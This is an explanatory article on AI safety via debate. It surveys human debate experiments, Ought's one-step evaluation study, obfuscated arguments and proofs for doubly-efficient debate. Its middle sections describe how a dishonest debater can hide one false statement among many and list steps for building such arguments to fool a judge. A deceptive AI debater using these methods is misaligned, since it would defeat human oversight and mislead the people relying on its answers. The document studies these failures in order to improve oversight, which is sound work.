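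Scoring rules still depend on a judge who can tell near-certainty from slight doubt. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and the largest disagreement on any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

### What the OpenAI team measured

The team reported very little measurement. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for her work, in which she had people play the models' part, saw what happened when they played strategically, and adjusted the rules. Neither write-up gives the percentage of correct judgements under the revised rules, so the results can't be compared with the 90% target. The researchers did most of the testing among themselves, and in at least one debate Barnes argued both sides. They wrote that cross-examination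 seemed to help in practice, but reported no comparison of debates with and without it.

There is stronger evidence that the earlier rules failed than that the revised ones work. One debate in which a dishonest debater escapes through ambiguous wording shows that the rules allow it, but a rule that survives a few debates between colleagues might still fail against a more inventive opponent. The team planned to look for such failures by running more debates, choosing harder questions, and offering a bounty to anyone who could beat a promising set of rules. By the end of 2020, it had also found a failure it could not fix, in which a dishonest argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate.

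### Short debates about stories

Researchers at New York University and Stony Brook University ran more controlled experiments with much simpler debates, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They used multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. They hired 14 experienced writers, who had read the passages, to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

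The 194 judges, recruited through Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could open the passage. Some saw nothing else, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. Judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. A quarter of the judges who answered a survey afterwards distrusted the arguments.

The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer responded to the other. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had professional writers write a counter-argument to each argument. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot round and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain. The payment at first rewarded them for answering if they were at least 60%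 sure, and later only if they were at least 75% sure.

| When it paid to answer | What the judge could read | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| At least 60% sure | Story, quotations and both rounds of argument | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| At least 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| At least 75% sure | Story, quotations and both rounds of argument | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

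None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain this, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

These experiments left out much of what makes debate promising in theory. The writers prepared everything in advance, the judges could not ask questions, and no round narrowed the dispute to a smaller claim. The judges could also search the story for themselves, so they did not have to rely on the arguments alone. The quotations helped and the arguments did not, which fits the idea that much of the benefit of a debate comes from the checkable piece of evidence at its end.

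*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, relying on what the experts said and quoted. They were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debate showed no such advantage when the experts were AI systems.

This is the best evidence from these trials that an opponent helps a human judge, but it is hard to compare with the earlier null results. The judges had less access to the text, the debaters could respond to each other, and the baseline was a lone expert who might be lying, whereas Parrish and colleagues used a reader with the text. Any of these changes could explain why the results differ. The debates also did not have to follow one disputed claim down a tree of subclaims, so the study provides little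 evidence about recursion.

The judges were also overconfident. When they said they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Some judges did much better than others. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Picking the best judges after seeing their results overstates how well they would do in a new test, but the spread suggests that choosing judges carefully may matter as much as the debate rules.

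### Checking one step out of context

With recursion, the judge only has to settle one small piece of an argument and doesn't need to understand the rest. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters must continue until they disagree about a single inference that is simple enough to check by its form. Alice can't avoid this by rejecting one statement after another, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

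The researchers expected readers to question whether people can really check logical statements containing words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. The iceberg case shows how that could happen. In their mathematical example, the judge concludes that an object is unique because it is defined in terms of two other things that are unique. The inference is valid only if "unique" has the same meaning throughout, and a judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether it does. Cross-examination could expose a change of meaning if the honest debater notices it.

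Irving and colleagues describe a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this is enough to judge the debate, just as a beginner can find the winner of a game of Go by checking that each move follows the rules and then counting the score. But they thought people might judge less accurately this way because it feels less natural.

Ought (2020) tested the idea directly in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. One expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert built a small argument tree for the claim, with sub-claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.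 The judges never saw the review. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the sub-claims or quotations below it. Ought accepted the expert's original claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges worked through the deepest trees, which had about four steps each, Ought's best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That is 69% accuracy, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and accuracy depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers. It fell to 55% with the median judgement and a cut-off of 75%.

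Ought also looked at nine false claims that had passed under middling settings. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim held that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and so could not point out the gap. In another case, the quotation "slumming brats" seemed to support the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the details that showed this were scattered through the review.

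Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good over a whole paragraph, with no single sentence that makes the point. Ought expected that larger trees and rebuttals that could include new claims would help with both kinds of error. OpenAI's debate rules already allowed written objections, so the China example might have gone differently under them.

The study was exploratory, and Ought listed its flaws. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the trees knowing the experiment's purpose, and they chose the settings after seeing the data. Some judges also saw several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to exclude answers affected by this. Most important for recursion, the deeper trees did not clearly outperform trees with only one step. The experiment offers some evidence that people can spot a bad step out of context, but not that splitting an argument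 further makes them better at it.

Ought chose claims about which its judges had no strong opinion, and few people have strong beliefs about the plot of an unfamiliar science fiction story, so we can learn little from these studies about belief bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes. Irving and colleagues suggested several responses to it. Several randomly chosen judges could vote, or more reliable judges' votes could count for more. They cited earlier studies in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone a person was to the bias. Instructions might also help, since people can score higher on science tests when asked for what they know rather than what they believe. Judges might improve with training or practice. If people judge some kinds of question badly, it may be enough to know which ones and not rely on debate for them.

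Skilled debaters might learn to exploit a judge's prejudices or to calm them, so debate could increase or reduce the judge's bias. Irving and colleagues proposed testing this by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then measuring how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

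## Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument supports a false claim and contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020, after finding that dishonest debaters in the OpenAI trials could often build such arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is too large to search and only a few of its steps are wrong. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

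Unlike in the prime-counting game, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know which part to dispute. Irving and colleagues had already recognised that real debaters might be unable to play optimally. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can create this situation in ordinary language, and that the result is hard to distinguish from honest play.

The earlier rule changes don't solve this problem. Cross-examination catches a debater who gives conflicting answers, but a liar with an obfuscated argument can state every step openly and answer consistently.

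### What the judge sees

A judge cannot reject every argument that looks obfuscated, because an honest argument can also be long, with many steps that must all be right. A dishonest debater can attack such an argument by saying that it contains a mistake somewhere and that finding the mistake would take too much work.

| | Honest argument under attack | Obfuscated argument under attack |
|---|---|---|
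| Conclusion | True | False |
| Defender's position | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| Attacker's position | There is probably a flaw, but I can't find it | The same |
| Result of checking one step | Always correct | Almost always correct |

Suppose an obfuscated argument has one bad step in 1,024, and the judge checks ten steps at random. All ten will be correct about 99% of the time, compared with every time for an honest argument. A judge who starts out giving the conclusion a 50% chance should therefore raise that to only about 50.2% after ten successful checks.

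The judge needs a rule for attackers who say an argument is flawed but can't point to the flaw. If the judge ignores them, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge believes them, a liar can defeat any long honest argument. An honest defender could solve this by convincing the judge that the attacker would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano list several reasons this may fail. That claim may be false, or the defender may not know whether it's true. Or the defender may know it from having seen many similar arguments, which is hard to convey to a judge who hasn't.

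### Hiding one false statement among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic how a liar can spread doubt evenly over an argument. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim F. The liar picks some proposition A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

1. A.
2. A implies F.

Statements 1 and 2 together imply F, so the decomposition is valid. In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So if A is true, statement 2 is false, and if A is false, statement 1 is false and statement 2 is true. Exactly one of the two is false, and the honest debater has no better than an even chance of picking it.

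The liar then defends each of these statements by splitting it again. To defend a statement S, the liar picks a new proposition P, again with a 50% chance of being true, and asserts "P implies S" and "(P implies S) implies S". Together, these two statements also imply S. The table shows when each is true.

| S | P | P implies S | (P implies S) implies S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
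| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true statement splits into two true ones, and a false statement splits into one true and one false, so the liar doesn't reuse the simpler form of the first split, "P" and "P implies S". If S were true and P false, that form would add a second false statement and make the flaw easier to find.

Each split doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one of them false. Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 statements, and twenty produce more than a million. If the judge checks k different statements chosen at random from the 1,024, the chance of finding the false one is k/1,024. A hundred checks would find it less than 10% of the time, and the judge would need 512 for an even chance.

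A debate that follows one path does no better. The honest debater has to guess at every split, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false statement. The small penalty for choosing the next topic was meant to discourage liars, but here it discourages the honest debater. If the penalty is a twentieth of a point, the honest debater loses half a point over ten choices for that chance of winning one point.

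The construction doesn't specify how the judge would check a statement at the bottom. If someone could find out whether A is true, the honest debater would know which half to attack, and would find the falsehood after learning ten such facts. So the liar needs a subject, such as factoring large numbers, in which the debaters can't tell which branch is wrong even though a judge can check any single statement at the bottom.

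### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two very large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond any known method, but a primality test can easily show that the number is not prime, and so has smaller factors, without finding them.

In Barnes and Christiano's example, the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, and offers the result of a primality test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater knows, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but can't say which. If it always could, it could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range.

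The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere, and both debaters can keep dividing their arguments. Checking the honest argument will always turn up a correct step, while checking the dishonest one will nearly always turn up a range with no factor and very rarely the factor itself.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the two arguments are different in kind. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in a primality proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, and Barnes told Filan that the proof isn't very long. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, while the judge would give no weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. A judge could also learn to refuse arguments that depend on factoring. But Barnes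 and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so a flaw in a serious-looking proof can be hard to find.

### Building the same thing in physics

The more worrying examples came from the physics puzzles in the OpenAI trials. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct a dishonest argument that wasn't distinguishable from an honest one for every question they had been studying. Their general method has these steps:

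1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim is substantial, so that assuming it when it is false would help you support a false answer.
4. Make sure that it also sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer, then do the same for the sub-claim.

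After enough repetitions, the liar may reach a sub-claim that happens to be true and is therefore easy to defend. Otherwise, the liar has collected false claims to assume along the way, and enough of them make a false answer easy to support.

The team published trees of this kind for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node contains a sub-question and its dishonest answer. In one tree, the wrong answer is that something speeds up, which is supposed to follow from answering "yes" to two sub-questions. A tree has a flaw if one of its answers is obviously worse than the honest alternative or doesn't follow from the answers below it. The researchers knew of no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half contained it.

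They compared these with partial trees for honest answers, which were also large, at about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument written out. In the tree for a puzzle called "Three bergs", the honest side had used more than 20 nodes and reached a checkable leaf in only one branch. It would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node. To repair that part, the debater would have had to restructure it around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy of both water and air. Weak points in a long argument are therefore not a sign that its conclusion is false.

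There is little evidence that people can routinely produce such arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of the arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could become good at producing them. A reader of the post noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball-on-a-string tree matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. He asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. They also thought that language models might be better than people at building such arguments.

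It is also unclear how much obfuscation helps a liar in free-text debate, where a liar can already be ambiguous or change the subject. Obfuscation matters most once better rules prevent those easier tricks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way that debate could fail to reproduce the result of the full argument. Expanding the whole argument would reveal the flaw, but that would take more computation than the debaters have.

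### How large an argument debate can support

Barnes and Christiano had originally hoped that debate could handle arguments too large for anyone to write out. A model would use learned shortcuts to navigate a huge tree of arguments and unpack only the disputed parts for the judge.

They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they wrote, then in terms of complexity theory we can trust only conclusions in MA. The name stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie, and he sends Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur runs a fast program that may also toss coins, for instance to decide which parts of the proof to check. A question is in MA if two conditions hold:

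- When the answer is "yes", Merlin has a proof that Arthur will very probably accept.
- When the answer is "no", Arthur will very probably reject anything Merlin sends.

MA is like NP with random checking allowed, so it covers roughly the conclusions whose full argument someone could write down. It does not cover a conclusion that needs an exponentially large argument, even if a debate would follow only a short path through that argument.

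Barnes and Christiano say that, in practice, we can trust an argument if we would have found its flaws by descending into its parts at random. This holds for arguments that can only be wrong if many of their parts are wrong, and for arguments that are small enough. Debate might still let a judge approve an argument much too long for a person to read, as long as it is small compared with the computation that goes into training.

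In Li and colleagues' example of a robust argument, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. If she says that 66 of them do and the majority in fact don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has better than a one in four chance of catching a lie, even if he doesn't know which papers are the problem. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false claim could change the majority, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. A single error is easiest to hide in an argument in which every part must hold, and the formal logic construction uses this kind of argument at every split.

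Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't rest on arguments small or robust enough to verify in this way. They say experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. An expert uses concepts that make the argument short, and may trust those concepts because of long experience. Without them the argument becomes long, and the expert may no longer be able to see where it goes wrong.

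The same could happen with an AI system. It may have learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly, while the liar builds an argument to which those concepts don't apply. Every argument that people can follow may then be too unwieldy for the model to find an error in. Or the model may be able to check an honest argument but have no way to convince the judge that it can.

### Reasoning and experience

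This rests on a working hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation, and the other is to generalise from data, as when someone recognises a pattern after seeing many examples. Debate is designed to verify step-by-step reasoning, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that it can do much to verify what a model has learned from patterns.

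Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says a problem is easier to solve using energy than using forces. It has no logical argument for this, but it has tried many problems and the energy approach has usually worked better. The other debater says the forces approach has worked better in its experience. In principle they could settle this by halving, as with the primes. The first debater would state how well the energy approach worked on each half of its training data, and its opponent would dispute one of the figures.

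But a model learns rules of thumb without keeping a record of how well each one did on each training example. Neither debater could say which half contained the false figure, so the debate would run into the same difficulty as the argument about RSA-2048, even if both debaters wanted to be truthful. Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped and would need to be combined with something else.

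One candidate is imitative generalisation, a proposal by Christiano and others that aims to go through the data once and produce a description of its contents that people can read and question. Barnes illustrated it with photographs of dogs. If all the huskies in the training set are standing in snow, a neural network might learn to call any snowy picture a husky, then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Under imitative generalisation, the system would instead search for written instructions that help people label the training photographs correctly and that people also find plausible in advance. It would choose instructions that describe a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog over ones that describe it as a picture with a lot of white in it, because people would find the first description more plausible. People would then use the chosen instructions to label new photographs, and a model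 would learn from those labels.

For harder subjects the instructions would be far too long to read, but a debate could help people judge them. Barnes said that nobody had a version of this method that seemed likely to work. The hardest part is finding a form for the instructions that people can understand and that is nearly as easy to train as a neural network. Until someone finds one, debate will remain limited in this area.

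### Ways out that people proposed

An obvious response is to debate whether the suspicious argument is obfuscated. The honest debater can't find the flaw but may be able to show that its opponent is arguing in a way that would hide one. The researchers agreed that this was the natural next step, but they worried that the honest debater's reasons may also come from experience, which debate verifies badly. For example, it may have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach makes things messy. Barnes said that she might find a dishonest argument in mechanics fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A liar can succeed even with an argument that every expert finds suspicious, if none of them can explain why to the judge.

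More general signs of obfuscation don't work well either. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but an honest one may too, since the honest debater has to replace its intuitions with steps the judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on many steps at once, but that is often true of honest arguments too.

Another suggestion was to have both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote short passages from the other's argument. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest debater would have to answer with the passage that supports it. The researchers said this would work and was close to how they imagined debate running in practice. But it is limited to arguments short enough to write down, so it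 doesn't go beyond MA. A model could easily write out a tree with a thousand leaves, but not one with a trillion. The proofs for limited debaters formalize this approach. Barnes and Christiano add that with enough computing power to check every step, a full debate might be unnecessary. Both sides could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them for mistakes.

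The judge could also refuse certain kinds of argument, such as those that depend on factoring. This requires a way to identify the kinds that allow obfuscation without excluding too many honest arguments. Li and colleagues propose a general test of whether a small change in the sub-claims would overturn the conclusion. In their debates, Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to such changes. They consider this restriction natural when people have to make fuzzy judgements at each step, since we should distrust a conclusion that would be overturned by one wrong judgement among many.

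The drawback is that some true claims have only sensitive arguments, at least among those a debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose prover-estimator debate uses a similar restriction, accept that their judge will reject such claims, because the judge can't distinguish them from false claims with equally sensitive arguments. The restriction may also be hard to avoid. Li and colleagues prove that no debate protocol can work with substantially fewer checks than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't examine how they reach their answers.

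### The same problem without an opponent

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can fail in a similar way. If the person who splits the question asks whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X and whether it has one above X, the model doesn't know, and it may answer "no" to both. The person would then conclude from two plausible answers that the number is prime. The researchers describe amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Such a decomposition can look like one that gives the right answer, and the only way to be sure may be to expand it fully.

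Splitting a question is therefore risky even when everyone is honest, because the parts can be harder to answer than the whole. For example, it is easy to test whether RSA-2048 is prime but very hard to determine whether it has a factor in a given range.

### A model with two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay from June 2024, defines the problem more exactly using two oracles. In complexity theory, an oracle is a source that answers single questions in one step. One oracle represents human judgement, and the other represents what the AI system has learned, so it can answer more questions than a person can. Either oracle can also return "don't know". The essay assumes that any answer from the AI oracle could in principle be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

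Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that depend on the AI oracle, and each would take 1,000 human-checkable steps to expand. The complete human version has a million steps. It is tempting to save most of that work:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000 steps.
2. Bob names one that he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones.
4. Bob names one of those, and a person checks it.

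Alice writes 2,000 steps in total, and with more levels the saving would be far greater. But the method already fails with two levels. Alice can fill her argument with questions to which the AI oracle's true reply is "I don't know", and write "yes" or "no" beside each one. If exactly one of these answers is wrong, Bob can't tell which step to dispute, because he has the same oracle, which can't answer the questions. He may have to expand all 1,000 steps, and the saving disappears. With factoring, for example, a liar can do this using little computation. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and writes that none contains a factor, which is wrong for at most two ranges.

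The essay explores a defence in which Bob shows that Alice is only pretending to be able to answer such questions. Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he made the number, so if the copy answers wrongly, he has shown that it was bluffing. The essay calls this a trapdoor question. The defence works only if Bob can make questions that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. If his numbers looked different, Alice could say "I don't know" to those and go on bluffing about the rest.

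Bob can't always make such questions. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into an output that nobody knows how to work backwards from. If the question asks for an input that produces an output fixed in advance, Bob can't plant an answer, because finding even one such input is as hard for him as for anyone else. If he is free to choose the output, he can pick an input, compute its output and ask Alice to find an input that gives that output.

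The essay also considers a more general recipe, in which Bob takes a problem and a random candidate answer and, if the answer fails the problem's test, reverses the test so that the answer passes. But this can turn an easy problem into one that no debater could be expected to solve. For example, it is easy to find out whether there is a short route between two points in a network. Reversing the test changes the question to whether there is a long route that never visits the same point twice, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to answer that in general.

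In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the fresh copy of Alice could always answer "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this would count against her only if Bob's questions were known to be about as hard as those in the debate. The researchers had no useful way to formalise that assumption, so they couldn't make the protocol work.

Another reader suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances that a judge could learn to recognise, since a liar has to spread the error over a great many leaves. The researcher thought weaker versions were common. For instance, Alice might be asked for the best design and offer the best one she has found so far, though she might find a better one with more work. Giving Bob more computing time would often expose this, and the judge could see whether the result changed depending on which side had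 more. The same test fails with factoring, because Bob can search for a very long time and still find nothing.

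## Proofs for limited debaters who write out the whole argument

A flaw can stay hidden in an obfuscated argument because nobody can search the whole argument. If the argument is short enough to write out, the honest debater can check every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debate rules for this case and proved that an honest debater who follows them has the advantage. They call the method doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge, while the 2018 theorem limited only the judge's.

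### A program with an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a task as a program that answers a question with yes or no. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. At any step, it can query an oracle with a yes-or-no question. The oracle stands for human judgement or for what they call "responses from nature", such as a sensor reading or a web search result. Alice claims the program's answer is yes, and Bob claims it is no.

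In their example, a researcher wants a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes this plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Drop any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks.
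3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Measure why the studies differ.

The plan serves as the program. Much of it is routine, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so the oracle answers that question.

The guarantee has two parts, each with a probability attached:

- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
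- Soundness: if the right answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

Here c must be above one half and s below it. The honest debater must work within a time limit, but the opponent may have unlimited computing power. Debate rules that meet these conditions make it harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues could only hope for.

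When a debater needs an oracle answer, it uses what it learned in training to predict what people would say. Real people answer the judge's oracle questions, so only those questions take up human time. After training, the two models still debate, but no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Irving and colleagues had thought that a trained system could state its answer without a debate.

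### Checking one step of a full transcript

Suppose first that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole program, including her prediction of each oracle answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries, and checks the step, asking the oracle at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins.

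If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice writes a transcript with no wrong steps, so she wins whichever step Bob names. If the true answer is no, a transcript that ends in yes must contain a wrong step. Bob finds it by running the program himself and comparing the two transcripts, and then names it. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the liar in either case, so c is 1 and s is 0.

For a program of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. Each debater needs to run the program only once, and the log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in a long transcript. The amount the judge reads grows with the length of one oracle question times log T, and the number of oracle questions doesn't grow with T.

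This matters most for long documents in which small errors are costly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Training a model to write contracts would normally require an expert to read every draft in full. With debate, the expert would read a few sentences that the models disagree about, however long the contract.

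The judge has to be able to look up one part of the transcript without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this ability as part of cross-examination. Without it, they use the midpoint protocol instead, and the judge's work grows with the size of the program's memory.

The method also applies when nobody has supplied a plan. The researcher might only ask whether caffeine improves learning, and tell the model to produce a plan, justify it and carry it out. Alice then writes the plan and its justification first. The program becomes "check that every step of the plan is clearly correct, then execute it", and the debate proceeds as before. The honest debater's time limit doesn't include the time to find a good plan.

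### Why randomness breaks the method

People disagree, so if 100 people read a study, perhaps 75 will say it has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model an oracle answer as a random draw, as if the judge picked a person at random and asked them. A program that uses such an oracle can produce many different legitimate transcripts, so an answer can be unlikely without being wrong.

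A liar can exploit this to rig a meta-analysis through choices that are each plausible. Suppose the caffeine literature contains 20 borderline studies, and raters are evenly split on whether each one is clearly flawed. Ten of the studies found that caffeine helps and ten found that it doesn't. Alice keeps the first ten and drops the others. Half of all raters would agree with her on any one study, so Bob can't name a step that is wrong. But if coin flips had decided all 20 cases, this exact pattern would come up only about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

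Irving and colleagues noted that the halving method has the same weakness. In a random process, Alice could choose a midpoint that is possible but very unlikely, and neither half would contain an impossible step.

### Tossing the coin together

The solution is to stop Alice from choosing the random outcomes. The debaters go through the program in order and do the following at each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer at this step is yes.
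2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
4. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, they write down yes, and otherwise no.
5. Bob may now stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability.

If Bob stops the debate at a step, the judge asks the oracle that step's question many times and calculates the fraction of yes answers. Alice wins if this fraction is close enough to the probability she stated. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript determines the winner.

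For example, suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a study. The two copies give 0.62 and 0.91, which add up to 1.53, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and the meta-analysis leaves it out. Alice can't control the result, because her copy gives its number without seeing the other one. If either number is random, the result is random too.

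Alice can now cheat only by misstating a probability. To be sure of dropping the ten unfavourable studies, she would have to claim that nearly all raters would call them flawed, when only half would. Bob then stops the debate at one of them, and the judge sends that study to raters. The dispute about caffeine is now about what share of people see a clear flaw in one study, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the study really is flawed.

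The guarantee is weaker than before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one with probability at most 2/5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the program, which they assume is right at least two-thirds of the time. The rest comes from small sampling errors by the debaters and the judge. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves the odds. If each debate has exactly a 3/5 chance of being right, the majority result of about 100 independent debates would be right roughly 98% of the time.

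### The Lipschitz condition

Alice could still misstate each probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. In a program with a million steps, an error of one part in a million at each step can add up to a large change in the final answer. The proof therefore needs a limit on how much small errors can affect that answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Lipschitz condition, a standard way in mathematics of saying that a small change in the input produces at most a proportionally small change in the output. Take the true oracle O and any other oracle O′. A program is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

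|P(yes using O) − P(yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

Here P is the probability that the program's final answer is yes. If K is 1 and no oracle probability changes by more than 1%, the final probability changes by less than 1%. This is one way to define stability, the property that a conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities it depends on.

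In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) explain the condition with a survey in which n people answer a yes-or-no question. Small errors in each person's probability of answering yes make little difference if the program reports the mean. If it reports the XOR, which is 1 when the number of yes answers is odd and 0 when it is even, changing any one answer flips the result.

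Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer no, and a small error gives each of them a 0.1% chance of answering yes. The expected mean rises from 0 to 0.1%, but the chance that the XOR is 1 rises from 0 to about 43%, so K is at least 430. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless, since no survey could measure people's answers accurately enough.

A majority vote falls in between. If 10,001 people each have a 50% chance of voting yes, raising that chance by 0.1 percentage points for everyone raises the chance that yes wins by about 8 points, which makes K about 80. If the vote isn't close, the same change makes almost no difference.

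With this condition, the rest of the proof is fairly simple. If Bob never stops the debate, the debaters have in effect run the program with a slightly different oracle, one that uses the probabilities Alice stated. The proof sets the required precision using a number d, equal to 150K. If a probability Alice states is off by 3/(4d) or more, which is half a percentage point when K is 1, an honest Bob will almost certainly stop the debate. Smaller errors change the final probability by less than K/d, or 1/150, in total.

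Every program of T steps meets the condition for some K no larger than a multiple of T, so the condition alone excludes no program. The size of K matters because the number of answers the judge needs grows with K². The debate saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

### What a constant number of questions means

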